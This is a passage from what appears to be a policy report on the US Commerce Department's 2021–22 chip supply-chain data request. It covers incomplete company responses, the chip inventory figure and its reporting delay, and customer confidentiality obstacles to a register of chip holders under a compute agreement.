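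Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, said that some replies had fallen short of what her department needed and that it would follow up with those companies one by one (Shepardson, 2022, *U.S. Commerce Dept says chips shortage to persist, will review some prices*). The department said it would pursue companies that had not replied and those whose answers were less complete than their peers'. It did not publish their names or what they had left out. TSMC said when it replied that its answer contained no customer-specific data.

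The Commerce Department's most quoted finding, that buyers' typical stock of chips had fallen from about 40 days' supply in 2019 to less than five in 2021, rested on little usable data. According to Knight's *US Commerce Department report highlights alarming chip inventory levels*, the figure was a median for 25 companies that use chips, out of more than 150 replies. It described September 2021, and the department published it the following January. A four-month delay hardly matters for understanding a shortage, but it would matter more under a compute agreement. At the growth rates Epoch AI estimates, the world would add more than 10 million H100-equivalents in four months of late 2026.

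Companies answered the request more readily with totals than with customer names. Foundries and chip designers promise their customers confidentiality, so voluntary answers tend to omit the names that a register of chip holders would need. A binding rule would at least let the companies disclose them, because confidentiality contracts normally allow disclosures that the law requires. For TSMC, that rule would have to come from Taiwan, or from the United States in a form that Taiwan accepts.
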